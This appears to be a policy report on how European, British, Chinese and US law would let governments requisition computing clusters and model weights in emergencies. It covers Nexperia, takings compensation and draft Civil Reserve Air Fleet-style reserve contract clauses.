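On 4 October 2025 China imposed export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites, which then needed licences to deliver to customers. The resulting chip shortage forced Honda and other carmakers to halt some production, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. On 1 November the United States and China announced a deal to resume exports, and Chinese authorities began to grant permission. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfers of equipment or knowledge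 between its sites.

By then the company had split. Its Chinese units had stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen in October, and headquarters accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Headquarters stopped sending them wafers directly. In November 2026 the head of Nexperia China, John Chang, claimed to have a local supply chain from design to manufacturing, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026). His unit was still moving existing products to that chain, so part of what he described was still planned.

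Whether the order improved Europe's supply of chips is unclear. It may have kept the wafer plants in Europe, but the shortage it was meant to prevent began within weeks, at the other end of the production chain. Karremans would answer that Europe would have been worse off once the plants had gone. That argument depends on his account of Zhang's plans, and the purpose of the court's investigation was not to judge whether the minister was right.

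The legal position in late 2026 was worse than either government probably wanted:

- In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, in a case in which Wingtech claims 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion).
- On 2 November a Dongguan court also forbade several Nexperia managers and entities to transfer shares, assets or intellectual property, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). Nexperia, meanwhile, is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others in Amsterdam.
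- On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China and, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan*, to stay out of Nexperia's daily operations. Penalties can reach €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China, according to the state-linked newspaper article Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

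Nexperia's temporary director and share administrator are now asking investors whether they want a majority or minority stake, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* (2026). Wingtech says the two officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group. They deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The minister's order was due to last until the end of September 2026, and the dispute has continued past that date.

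### How the Dutch act would apply to AI

The 1952 act would probably cover model weights, because its original text, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), defines goods to include incorporeal things. The drafters added these to give the law the widest possible reach. The act also applies to anyone who owns, possesses or uses the goods, so a minister could address both the owner of a cluster and its tenant.

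An order also binds later holders of the same goods. Suppose the hypothetical developer with 40,000 accelerators were in the Netherlands, and the minister ordered it to keep them there. If a lender repossessed the accelerators and sold them, the order would still bind the buyer, whereas a contract with the developer normally would not.

The minister's power to demand computing time is less clear. The act lets him order changes to how someone uses goods, which might cover running government work on a cluster, but only if the order is necessary to keep goods available in case of war, danger of war or related extraordinary circumstances. An order to keep 8,000 accelerators in working condition fits that purpose, but an order to hand them over for 90 days looks more like requisition for use.

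An order covering model weights would have to forbid copying the file as well as moving it. The act allows a minister to require compliance outside the country, so weights stored abroad are not automatically beyond its scope. The case of Nexperia's Chinese factories shows that this power may have little effect if local managers refuse to comply and a local court supports them. Parliament has amended the act since 1952, so officials should check its current wording before relying on any of these powers.

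### British Steel

In April 2025 British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was no longer buying enough raw materials to keep the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running. Blast furnaces are very difficult to restart once they go cold. The British government recalled Parliament from its Easter break, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act became law on 12 April, the same day ministers introduced it.

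The act lets the minister order a steel company to keep certain assets running if the company has stopped using them, or might stop, and he considers their continued use to be in the public interest. If the company does not comply, he can do the work himself, and officials can enter the site by force. The act makes disobedience a crime, allows for compensation and has no expiry date.

Officials went to Scunthorpe, raw materials arrived and government funding kept the furnaces lit. Jingye kept its shares because the act gave ministers no power to take them. Ministers would need Jingye's agreement or further legislation to do that. The state therefore had to pay to run a plant whose ownership remained unsettled. The same could happen with a data centre, which needs money for power and staff from the first day of government control.

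The act covers only steel, so it would not help with a cluster or model weights, even if a foreign parent owned the company. But it shows that a British government with a parliamentary majority can create a power over one industry in a day. This approach would work better for clusters than for weights, because an owner who hears that a bill is coming can't move a large cluster abroad before Parliament passes it, but can copy the weights.

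### The Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader and already in force. It lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. The regulations can provide for the requisition or confiscation of property, "with or without compensation". They must be proportionate, urgently needed and compatible with human rights law, which limits a minister's power to take property without paying for it.

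A computing cluster in Britain is ordinary property, but it is less clear whether a shortage of computing amounts to an emergency. Commercial inconvenience would not be enough. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lists disruption of health services, energy supply and communication systems among the threats to human welfare, so the government would have a stronger case if it showed that a hospital network or power grid depended on the cluster.

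Britain's emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them, but ministers can make new ones. To use 8,000 accelerators for the 90 days in the hypothetical developer's call-up contract, ministers would need at least three consecutive sets of regulations and would have to justify each set separately. The government can requisition property in Britain even if its owner is foreign. To obtain model weights stored abroad, it would need a person or company under its jurisdiction that could retrieve them.

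### German trusteeships

Germany took control of Russian-owned companies but at first left title with their owners. Gazprom Germania, a Gazprom subsidiary, controlled important gas storage and trading businesses. In spring 2022 Gazprom tried to transfer it to an obscure buyer, which ordered its liquidation. On 4 April the economics ministry made the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy and telecoms networks, trustee of the company. The agency could exercise Gazprom's voting rights and replace managers.

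The ministry relied on the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which allows it to restrict individual dealings with foreigners that endanger important security interests. Russia then imposed sanctions on the company, which cut it off from Russian gas. Germany supported the company with large state-backed loans, continued the trusteeship under the Energy Security Act, and nationalised the company in November. The trusteeship had stopped a liquidation but could not restore the supplies its parent had provided.

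In September 2022, the same agency became trustee of Rosneft Deutschland, which had stakes in three German refineries. The Energy Security Act permits a trusteeship for up to six months at a time if an operator of critical energy infrastructure might otherwise fail to do its job. Rosneft challenged the order and lost in the Federal Administrative Court in March 2023. Germany kept renewing the trusteeship instead of taking ownership.

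Rosneft still owned its German business when the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft in October 2025, so the business needed an American licence for banks and suppliers to keep dealing with it. Nexperia had a similar problem because an American rule extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of restricted companies, and the Dutch government tried to get Nexperia an exemption. A trustee running a Chinese-owned cluster in Europe might likewise be unable to buy replacement accelerators from Nvidia.

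The Energy Security Act would not cover a cluster merely because it uses a lot of electricity. The Foreign Trade and Payments Act would give the government a stronger basis for acting on a German computing company with a foreign parent, especially if the parent were about to move the company's model weights or machines abroad, but a weak one in a purely German dispute. Neither law reaches a file that only the foreign parent holds.

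### French requisition

French law fits AI services better than any other law described here. A military planning law of 1 August 2023 rewrote the Defence Code's requisition rules, which were based largely on texts from 1938 and 1959. The cabinet can now order requisition when a present or foreseeable threat affects activities essential to the life of the nation, the protection of the population or certain other fundamental interests. The order may cover any person, company, goods or services needed to meet the threat. A separate provision allows requisition in urgent cases to protect national defence interests.

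Because services are included, the government could ask for computing time or access to a model without arguing that either counts as equipment. It could also requisition engineers, whereas an order under the American DPA leaves them free to resign. French civil law also recognizes intangible property, which supports the argument that weights are goods, but it is unclear how a court would treat an order for weights.

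The 2023 law also lets the state require defence suppliers to hold stocks and fill government orders first, much as rated orders do under the DPA. The state could use these powers on a company such as the French developer Mistral if the company held a defence contract. The broader requisition power would cover the local machines and staff of an American developer's French subsidiary, but the state would get the model weights only if the subsidiary had a copy or could obtain one.

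### European Union priority requests

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026, is weaker. Once the Council of the EU has activated emergency mode, the European Commission can ask companies in the Union to prioritise orders for crisis-relevant goods. A company can decline. If it accepts, the request takes precedence over its other obligations, and the company has some protection against claims from customers who have to wait.

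The act recognises that services can be relevant to a crisis, but its priority requests concern the production and supply of goods, so they do not cover computing time. A request for new servers is more plausible, although the act excludes semiconductors, which include accelerators. The EU's Chips Act separately allows priority orders for chip production in a crisis. These might produce more accelerators later but would not make available any that are already running.

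A company established in the Union can receive a request even if its parent is foreign. But the request is voluntary and covers only goods, so the EU could not use it to make the company hand over model weights, wherever they were stored.

### China's mobilization law

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, allows requisition once the state has decided to mobilize and its reserves cannot meet the need in time. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on general or partial mobilization. Organisations and individuals must accept the requisition of facilities, equipment, sites and other materials they own or use. The law exempts the homes and daily necessities of individuals and families, and those of welfare institutions such as orphanages and homes for the elderly.

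A computing cluster in China clearly counts as a facility and as equipment, and the duty applies whether its owner is Chinese or a subsidiary of a foreign company. The text applies less clearly to model weights, because it was written for physical resources. Requisitioning a server might in practice also give the government the weights stored on it, but not weights stored abroad.

The state must return the property after use and restore anything it has altered. If it cannot, or if the requisition causes direct economic loss, the owner is entitled to compensation under state rules. Direct loss may not include profits that a cloud company loses when displaced customers do not come back.

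Beijing gained leverage over Nexperia without mobilization. It used export licensing to control what left the Chinese factories, and court orders now restrict who can buy those factories. Both tools work in peacetime, and neither transfers ownership.

### Three tests for the powers

The table applies each law to a cluster on national soil, to weights stored abroad and to a local subsidiary with a foreign parent.

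| Power | Cluster on national soil | Weights stored abroad | Subsidiary with a foreign parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Yes, to keep it in place and working; doubtful for computing time | Possibly in law; hard to enforce | Yes, as with Nexperia |
| UK steel act | No | No | Steel companies only |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Yes, in a qualifying emergency | Only through someone within reach who can retrieve them | Yes |
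| German Foreign Trade and Payments Act | Possibly, if foreign dealings create a danger | Only by restricting a company within reach | Yes, its strongest use |
| German Energy Security Act | No | No | Energy companies only |
| French Defence Code | Yes, including services and staff | Only through someone within reach who can retrieve them | Yes |
| EU priority requests | No for computing time; possibly for new hardware | No | Yes, but it can decline |
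| Chinese mobilization law | Yes, after mobilization | Very unlikely | Yes |

A local cluster is of limited use to a government that needs a particular foreign model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026, a European government could not have run either model without a usable copy of the weights, even if it had requisitioned every accelerator in its territory. A local copy might be encrypted, and the parent company in the United States might hold the keys.

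## What the state must pay when it takes or uses private property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. It seldom lets an owner stop a taking that Congress has authorised. The owner instead gives up the property and sues the government for money, usually in the Court of Federal Claims.

The amount depends on what the government does:

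| Government action | Example | What it owes | What it does not normally owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes title | Keeps the accelerators for good | Market value at the time of the taking | Lost profits, moving costs, goodwill |
| Takes temporary use | Runs its own work on them for 90 days | Market rent, plus damage beyond ordinary wear | Profits lost because a product is late |
| Regulates use | Bars foreign users from a model | Nothing, unless the restriction goes too far | The owner's lost sales |
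| Displaces other customers | Fills a cluster that others had booked | Payment to the owner only | The customers' losses |

A rated order seldom raises these questions, because the government is buying a service on the supplier's regular terms.

### Taking title and regulating use

The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government must pay for movable property it takes, as it must for land. A federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop free of charge, 47 percent in one season. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the missing raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court held that the demand was a taking even though growers kept a right to any net proceeds. The same rule would apply to accelerators, which are also movable property.

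An owner who loses title receives only the property's market value. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the Supreme Court acknowledged that a private seller would also consider lost profits, moving costs and goodwill, but it excluded them from the compensation. If the government took title to a developer's 8,000 accelerators, the developer would receive their market value but nothing for the months it spent waiting for replacements.

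The state pays much less when it restricts how an owner uses property than when it takes the property. To decide whether a restriction is a taking that requires compensation, courts consider its economic impact, the character of the government's action, and whether it upsets expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested. In 1942 the War Production Board closed nonessential gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war, but did not occupy the mines. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that this was not a taking.

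Anthropic would probably have had a weak claim to compensation for the 18 days in June 2026 when export controls led it to switch off two models, because the controls look like a restriction on use rather than a taking. An order to leave 8,000 accelerators idle would look like a restriction on use too. If officials ran government work on those machines, that would look much more like a taking.

### Taking temporary use

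General Motors had leased a Chicago warehouse for 20 years and fitted it out to store car parts. In June 1942 the government took over about 93,000 square feet of it for a year. A jury awarded $38,597.86, based on the rent for bare floor space. The company said moving out had cost it more than $46,000 and it had lost more than $31,000 in fixtures and equipment. It still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent.

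The Supreme Court rejected the jury's measure and held that the right price was what a long-term tenant would charge a temporary occupier for a building already in use. Moving costs could be evidence of that price, and the government also had to pay for damage to fixtures. For a computing cluster, the equivalent is the price of a short rental of working machines, including the cost of moving other people's data and jobs off them. The lower rate in a five-year contract would be evidence of that price but would not settle it.

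The hypothetical developer's 8,000 accelerators would provide 17.28 million accelerator-hours over 90 days (8,000 × 24 × 90). At an assumed $2.50 each, the state would owe $43.2 million, unless a contract had already set the rate, as contracts for reserve air fleets do.

Rental prices published in autumn 2026 vary widely with the chip and the terms. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) gives a November median of $1.60 an hour for a group of older chips that includes Nvidia's H100, and $5.45 for chips released since 2024. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) lists an H100 at $2.73 from Akash, which published the article. Amazon charges $5.97 for an H100 in a prepaid block of capacity, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

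| Price basis | Per accelerator-hour | 8,000 accelerators for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Median for older chips (Sarı) | $1.60 | $27.6 million |
| Assumed rate | $2.50 | $43.2 million |
| H100 from Akash (Narahari) | $2.73 | $47.2 million |
| Median for newest chips (Sarı) | $5.45 | $94.2 million |
| H100 in an Amazon block (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $103.2 million |

The assumed rate is reasonable for H100s but much too low for the newest chips. Amazon's price may be the closest match to the General Motors test, because it covers a short, fixed reservation. But a customer renting 8,000 accelerators would normally negotiate a discount, and cloud prices include power and staff that the state might supply itself. A court could get better evidence from an index such as the one described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines advertised prices with surveys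 of contract prices.

Compensation also depends on the date of the taking. Rental prices for Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz. The same 90 days would have cost $39.9 million at the first price and $85.5 million at the second. An owner can benefit from a general shortage, but cannot charge extra because the government's need is urgent.

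### Lost customers and interrupted training

That limit comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), which also deals with lost customers. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and washed soldiers' clothes there until March 1946. The owner had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year, plus $45,776.03 for damage to the plant beyond ordinary wear.

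The Court approved both amounts and held, by five votes to four, that the owner could also claim for the temporary loss of its customers. The owner would need solid evidence that a buyer of the business would have paid for those relationships, such as unusually high earnings or records of past spending to win customers. The dissenters objected that the Army had never used the customer list and should not have to pay for it.

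The hypothetical developer would find it hard to make this claim if the state took only 8,000 accelerators, because it could move its paying customers to the remaining 32,000. If the state took the whole cluster, the developer would be in much the same position as the laundry. If its customer relationships earned $20 million a year beyond a normal return on the machines, its claim for 90 days would be about $4.9 million. The claim would not increase if the customers never came back, because the Court limited compensation to the value of the relationships during the occupation.

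Taking accelerators can also interrupt a training run. If all 40,000 were working on one run, losing a fifth of them for 90 days would delay it by about 18 days. If engineers also needed three days to restart the run on the remaining 32,000, those machines would lose 2.3 million hours of work, worth about $5.8 million at $2.50 an hour.

The developer could argue that any owner would add this cost to the rent before giving up part of a running cluster, which would bring the compensation to about $49 million. That argument fits the General Motors decision reasonably well. But the developer would probably get nothing for the revenue it lost by releasing its model 18 days late, because courts treat lost profits as a consequence of the taking rather than part of the property taken.

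### Operating losses

A government that takes over a whole company may also become responsible for its losses. During a threatened miners' strike in 1943, the United States took control of the Pewee Coal Company's mine for just over five months. The mine lost $36,128.96 in that time, but the Court of Claims awarded the company only $2,241.26, the part of the loss it attributed to government operation, mainly extra payments to the miners.

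The Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), but the five disagreed about why. Four of them thought that a government operating a business should generally bear its losses and keep its profits. Justice Reed, who cast the fifth vote, would have made the government pay only for losses it had caused. The Court did not have to choose between these views because the company had not appealed for the rest of the money it claimed.

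The choice between these views could be expensive for the state if the company were an AI developer already losing money. On Reed's view, the state would owe the developer for paid work that officials cancelled, but not for losses the developer would have made anyway. Officials should budget for the broader view, because a later court could adopt it.

### Who gets the money

Customers usually get nothing from the government when it displaces their orders. The Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel plate at below the market price. In October 1917 the government requisitioned the mill's entire output for 1918 and forbade the mill to fill Omnia's order. Omnia put its loss at $990,000. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had taken the steel but only ended the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. A cloud customer in the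 same position would have no claim against the government, or against the cluster's owner if the Defense Production Act's liability shield applied.

The result changes if the government takes over the customer's contract. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), the government had seized a half-built ship and kept the benefit of the buyer's payments, plans and low contract price. The Supreme Court held that it had taken the buyer's contract rights. A court could likewise find that officials took a customer's contract rights if they used the customer's prepaid computing time at the price the customer had negotiated.

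A tenant is better protected than a customer who buys a service, because a lease is a property interest. Depending on the wording of its contracts, Anthropic might therefore receive compensation for losing the chips it leases through the Blackstone financing but not for losing its capacity at Colossus.

Under *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), when the government takes the whole remaining term of a lease, the tenant receives the market value of that use minus the rent it would have paid. Suppose a tenant was paying $2.00 an hour for each of 8,000 accelerators, had 90 days left, and could have rented them out at $2.50. The remaining use would be worth $43.2 million, of which the tenant would receive $8.6 million and the owner $34.6 million. But many leases end automatically if the government condemns the property, and in *Petty Motor* a tenant with such a clause could recover nothing.

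A lender's security over an asset is also protected property. If the state used the hypothetical developer's accelerators for 90 days, the lender would keep its security, and the rent would go to the developer unless the loan agreement directed it to the lender. If the state took title to the 8,000 machines, the lender could claim against the compensation award. Those machines account for $200 million of the $1.0 billion debt if it is spread evenly across the cluster. The military, as landlord, would have no claim to payment for machines it does not own.

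### Putting a price on model weights

The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about pesticides, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and could publish much of it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets that state law recognises as property. An owner loses that property once others learn the secret or may use it, even if the owner can still use the information.

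Monsanto could have a claim only for data it had submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. It had no claim for later data because it knew the conditions when it submitted them. A developer would likewise give up much of its claim by delivering weights under clear published terms, but it would have a strong claim if officials seized the weights, or passed them to a competitor after promising secrecy.

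Congress might try to avoid paying by making delivery of the weights a condition of selling any model. *Monsanto* gives this some support, because the company had accepted disclosure in return for permission to sell pesticides. But in *Horne* the Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a government benefit, and distinguished pesticides because they are dangerous. The government would have to show that AI models are dangerous in a similar way, which would be easier for a model with proven cyberattack capabilities than for an ordinary chatbot. The legal scholar Kapczynski criticises the wider trend, arguing that companies now claim almost any confidential information as a trade secret and use the Takings Clause to resist disclosure laws.

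Even if the government clearly owes compensation, the amount is hard to set. The developer keeps its own copy, so paying the model's full value would be too much. Leading developers rarely sell copies of their weights, so there is no market price. A leak could also destroy far more value than the government gained from using the model.

One way to value the model is to estimate the cost of recreating it. A 100-day training run on all 40,000 accelerators would use 96 million accelerator-hours, or $240 million at $2.50 an hour, excluding staff and failed experiments. This cost is easy to document, but it doesn't fall when competitors release a better model.

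An income valuation instead estimates the profit that the developer would lose. If exclusive control of a model earned an extra $10 million a month at first, and that amount halved every six months, the total would be about $87 million. If it halved every twelve months, the total would be about $173 million. PitchBook's estimate of how long a lead lasts is also six to twelve months, so two honest experts could differ by a factor of two on this assumption alone.

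The third approach is to estimate what a willing developer would charge for a secure copy that only the government could use. This licence fee is the best measure when the weights stay secret, because it prices the limited use the government takes. If officials disclosed the weights to competitors, lost income would be a better measure, since the Supreme Court looked to the loss in market value of Monsanto's data. Disputes over the amount could go to binding arbitration, as they did under the pesticide law, which let later applicants rely on a company's data if they offered to pay.

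The statute on government use of patents and copyrights, 28 U.S.C. 1498, is of limited help to a government that wants to use a private AI model. It lets the government, and contractors working with its authorisation, use a patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use. A similar rule applies to copyright. The statute would help if a patent covered part of the software needed to run a model. But it does not cover trade secrets, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. The statute also does not require a developer to hand over a file that the government does not have.

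### The European property right

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. It does not mention compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights normally expects a state that takes ownership of property to pay an amount reasonably related to its value. This amount can be less than the market price. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the court accepted the compensation that Britain had paid for nationalised aircraft and shipbuilding companies, although the former owners considered it far too low.

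Temporary requisition is more likely to count as control of the property's use. Compensation is then one factor in whether the state has struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. A European government might therefore pay less than $43.2 million for the same 90 days, particularly in a serious emergency. A government that takes title has less freedom with a foreign owner, because the article then also requires it to follow international law, and *Lithgow* held that only foreigners can rely on that protection. An American company that lost title to a cluster in France could have a stronger claim to full payment than a French one.

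## Writing a contract for emergency use of a computing cluster

When a government takes property without a contract, a court may settle the price years later. A contract can set the price beforehand, and also practical details such as who runs the machines. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF), in which American airlines promise aircraft and crews to the military for emergencies, has used such contracts for more than 70 years.

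### How the air fleet works

The Berlin Airlift of 1948–49 strained the military's transport aircraft, and guidance from President Truman led to the creation of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) in 1952, according to Wales's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet Enhancement Program* (1998). Airlines join voluntarily. The fleet had about 441 aircraft from 27 carriers in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024).

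The military can activate the fleet in three stages. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war and Stage III for national mobilisation. Carriers must have aircraft and crews ready within 24 to 72 hours, depending on the stage, according to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. They keep operating their own aircraft and can refuse a mission because of operational risk. In 2003 Stage II involved 291 aircraft and Stage III 927, according to Government Executive's *Defense taps commercial aircraft for Middle East deployments* (2003).

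The military asks for volunteers before it activates a stage, and it has activated the fleet only three times:

| Activation | Aircraft | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, August 1990 to May 1991 | 38 in Stage I, then 10 more in Stage II, plus volunteers | More than 96 percent of 5,311 missions completed |
| Iraq War, from February 2003 | 78 from 22 airlines in Stage I | Only the 47 passenger aircraft at first, with 31 cargo aircraft in reserve |
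| Evacuation from Afghanistan, August 2021 | 18 from six airlines | More than 420 flights |

The 2003 figures come from Gilmore's *DoD Activates Commercial Airlift Reserves for Troops* (2003), and the 2021 figures from Federal Times. The Gulf War figures come from the Department of Defense Inspector General's audit, *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (1992). All 38 aircraft in Stage I were available within 24 hours. Stage II added only 10 more because airlines had already volunteered many of the aircraft they had promised for it. The auditors called the programme a success, but warned that airlines had volunteered partly because the crisis had reduced their commercial traffic.

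Airlines join the Civil Reserve Air Fleet mainly for the military's peacetime business. From January to September 1990, participating carriers earned more than $800 million from it. Under 10 U.S.C. 9512, the government sets a "fair and reasonable" rate and may give more business to airlines that commit more capacity. The U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* says that in 2014 an airline in the international part of the fleet had to commit at least 30 percent of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15 percent of its suitable cargo aircraft, with four crews for each aircraft. The incentive to join weakens when the military has less to ship. *CRAFting a New Structure*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes this happening as freight to Afghanistan declined.

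In the Gulf War, the military paid airlines the same rate for emergency missions as for peacetime ones, so neither side had to bargain during the crisis. Auditors compared this rate with commercial and other government rates and found that it cost the government the least. Airlines could not buy reasonably priced insurance for flights outside the United States, so the government covered their losses.

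### Defence features and Pan Am's 747s

In the 1980s the military also paid airlines to fit passenger aircraft with cargo doors and stronger floors to carry military freight. The current law on such agreements is 10 U.S.C. 9513, *Contracts for the inclusion or incorporation of defense features*. Each contract requires the airline to commit the aircraft to CRAF. During any activation, the airline must operate the aircraft for the Defense Department "notwithstanding any other contract or commitment", at fair and reasonable rates. This duty lasts only as long as the airline owns or controls the aircraft.

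Subsection (c) requires the airline to repay a percentage of the government's money, which the contract sets, if:

- the aircraft is destroyed or becomes unusable;
- the defence features become unusable or are no longer on the aircraft;
- control of the aircraft passes to someone unable or unwilling to take on the airline's obligations;
- the aircraft loses its US registration for a reason that was not beyond the airline's control.

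The transfer provision does not stop a sale or bind the buyer. If the buyer refuses the obligations, the government has a claim for money against the seller but no longer has the aircraft.

Subsection (e) reserves the aircraft exclusively for the Defense Department during an activation, despite the Defense Production Act, unless the department releases them. A computing contract could not do this by itself, because one department's agreement cannot override the president's statutory powers. Without a similar law, another agency might use a rated order to claim the same accelerators.

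Between 1983 and 1990 the military spent $582 million on 23 modified aircraft. Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) had 18 of the 22 still in service in April 1991, all Boeing 747s. The government had paid the full cost of modifying them and paid in advance for the extra fuel the heavier aircraft would burn. But the standard contract stated that the government had no interest of any kind in the aircraft.

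Pan Am filed for bankruptcy on 8 January 1991. Six of the modified 747s soon went back to the leasing companies, so Pan Am owed the government a refund of more than $123 million. Losing all 18 would have raised the refund to about $404 million, including more than $251 million for fuel and related costs. The Department of Defense Inspector General doubted that the military could recover all of it. The leasing companies owed the military nothing, since only Pan Am had signed the contract. According to Wales, who counts 19 aircraft in total, five eventually went into government use and other carriers bought the rest.

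The modifications had been of little use in the war. Airlines had to provide these aircraft only in Stage III, which the military never activated. Some flew anyway, but they made only 81 of more than 2,800 cargo flights. Congress cancelled the modification programme in 1991. The Air Force wanted to continue it, but acknowledged that future spending might need to be protected by liens, which are claims against the aircraft.

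### British tankers and American satellites

Under a 27-year contract signed with Britain in 2008, the private company AirTanker owns 14 Voyager aircraft, Airbus A330s adapted for refuelling and transport. The Royal Air Force uses nine as its core fleet. The other five are a reserve that can fly for commercial airlines such as Jet2, subject to recall, and the income helps to offset the cost of keeping them.

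The Voyager arrangement has an advantage over CRAF because the military uses the same type of aircraft every day and so already knows the reserve planes. A government could likewise run its own work on part of a cluster and let the owner rent out identical machines, subject to recall. But a 27-year term would make little sense for chips that become outdated in a few years.

The US Space Force had to adapt the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) model to satellite services when it designed its Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve. Craig Miller, who ran government business at the satellite company Viasat, said in a 2023 interview that modern networks can move capacity between customers in real time, according to Federal Times. The military could therefore pay a retainer for extra capacity without taking possession of a satellite. Aviation Week's *U.S. Space Force Crafts Civil Reserve Model For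 Satellite Services* reports that the Space Force now has an agreement similar to CRAF's.

David Gauthier, a former official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, pointed out that airliners can stay out of a war zone, but commercial satellites are always within an enemy's reach and may become targets as soon as their owner announces military work.

Clusters resemble satellites in both respects. Their owners can move work between machines with software, but they can't move the building out of danger. Iranian drones attacked Amazon's data centres in March 2026, so a contract should cover attacks before a call-up as well as during one.

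### Clauses for the hypothetical developer

The draft clauses below set the terms on which the state can use 8,000 of the hypothetical developer's 40,000 accelerators in an emergency, at an assumed price of $2.50 per accelerator-hour. Access to the developer's model needs a separate agreement.

> *Trigger.* The Secretary of Defense may call up reserved accelerators, in writing, for an urgent defence need that volunteers and the department's own machines cannot meet. The limit is 2,000 accelerators in a regional crisis or disaster and 8,000 in a war or after an attack on the United States. Call-ups may total no more than 90 days in any twelve months.

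The two limits follow CRAF's stages, and the secretary can call up fewer machines if fewer are enough. The secured machines are available from the first stage, because the military could not compel airlines to provide its modified aircraft in the Gulf War. The state must try volunteers and its own machines first, so it cannot call up machines merely because the contract price is below the market price. A developer might ask for a narrower trigger, such as a declared national emergency. This would give the developer more certainty, but the state could lose days waiting for the declaration.

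> *Notice.* The developer must hand over up to 2,000 accelerators within 24 hours and the rest within 72 hours. Rent begins when the machines pass an agreed test.

These times match those for airlines. Saving a job can be quick, but the developer also has to erase customers' data, load government software and test the connections. Each day that 8,000 accelerators spend changing over is worth $480,000 at the assumed price. The state could demand a faster handover, but the developer might then have to keep some machines idle all year.

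> *Minimum capacity.* The developer must supply 8,000 working accelerators in one connected block, with enough power, cooling, storage and network capacity to run them at full speed. It must also keep enough security-cleared engineers to operate them day and night. If it replaces its accelerators, it must reserve one fifth of the site's new computing capacity, and never less than the original block could provide.

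The clause specifies working capacity because, in the Gulf War, the military paid for airlift capacity it could not use. It was short of cargo aircraft, so it had TWA remove the seats from four 747s and lay plywood floors. Crews had to load everything by hand through the passenger doors. The military paid for 90 tons of capacity on each mission, but the average load was 11.42 tons. A government could similarly pay for accelerators and get little use from them because the network is slow or the software is incompatible.

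Accelerators also fail. McNulty puts the failure rate for GPUs in data centres at roughly 9 percent a year, which would mean losing about 720 of the 8,000. The developer can meet its duty with replacements, provided they have the same security protection.

The rule on new chips keeps the reserve useful as technology improves. If the developer replaced all 40,000 accelerators with 20,000 that were twice as fast, it would have to reserve 4,000 of them, which would do the same work as the original 8,000.

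A cluster needs engineers to run it, just as an aircraft needs a crew. Covering one job around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. Security clearances can take months, so the developer should start the process when it signs the contract. A staffing clause can't prevent engineers from resigning, but it gives the developer a reason to train substitutes and pay people to stay.

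> The developer must keep the state's security features working and allow an inspection every six months. When the state calls up the cluster in an emergency, the state decides what work to run. The developer operates the equipment and may refuse only work that would endanger people or damage the machines.

The Defense Department also reviews CRAF airlines every six months. The developer's right to refuse is deliberately narrow, because a broader one would make the state depend on the developer's consent during an emergency. A developer with strong views on surveillance or autonomous weapons may object even though its own model is not involved, so the parties should agree on any forbidden uses before signing.

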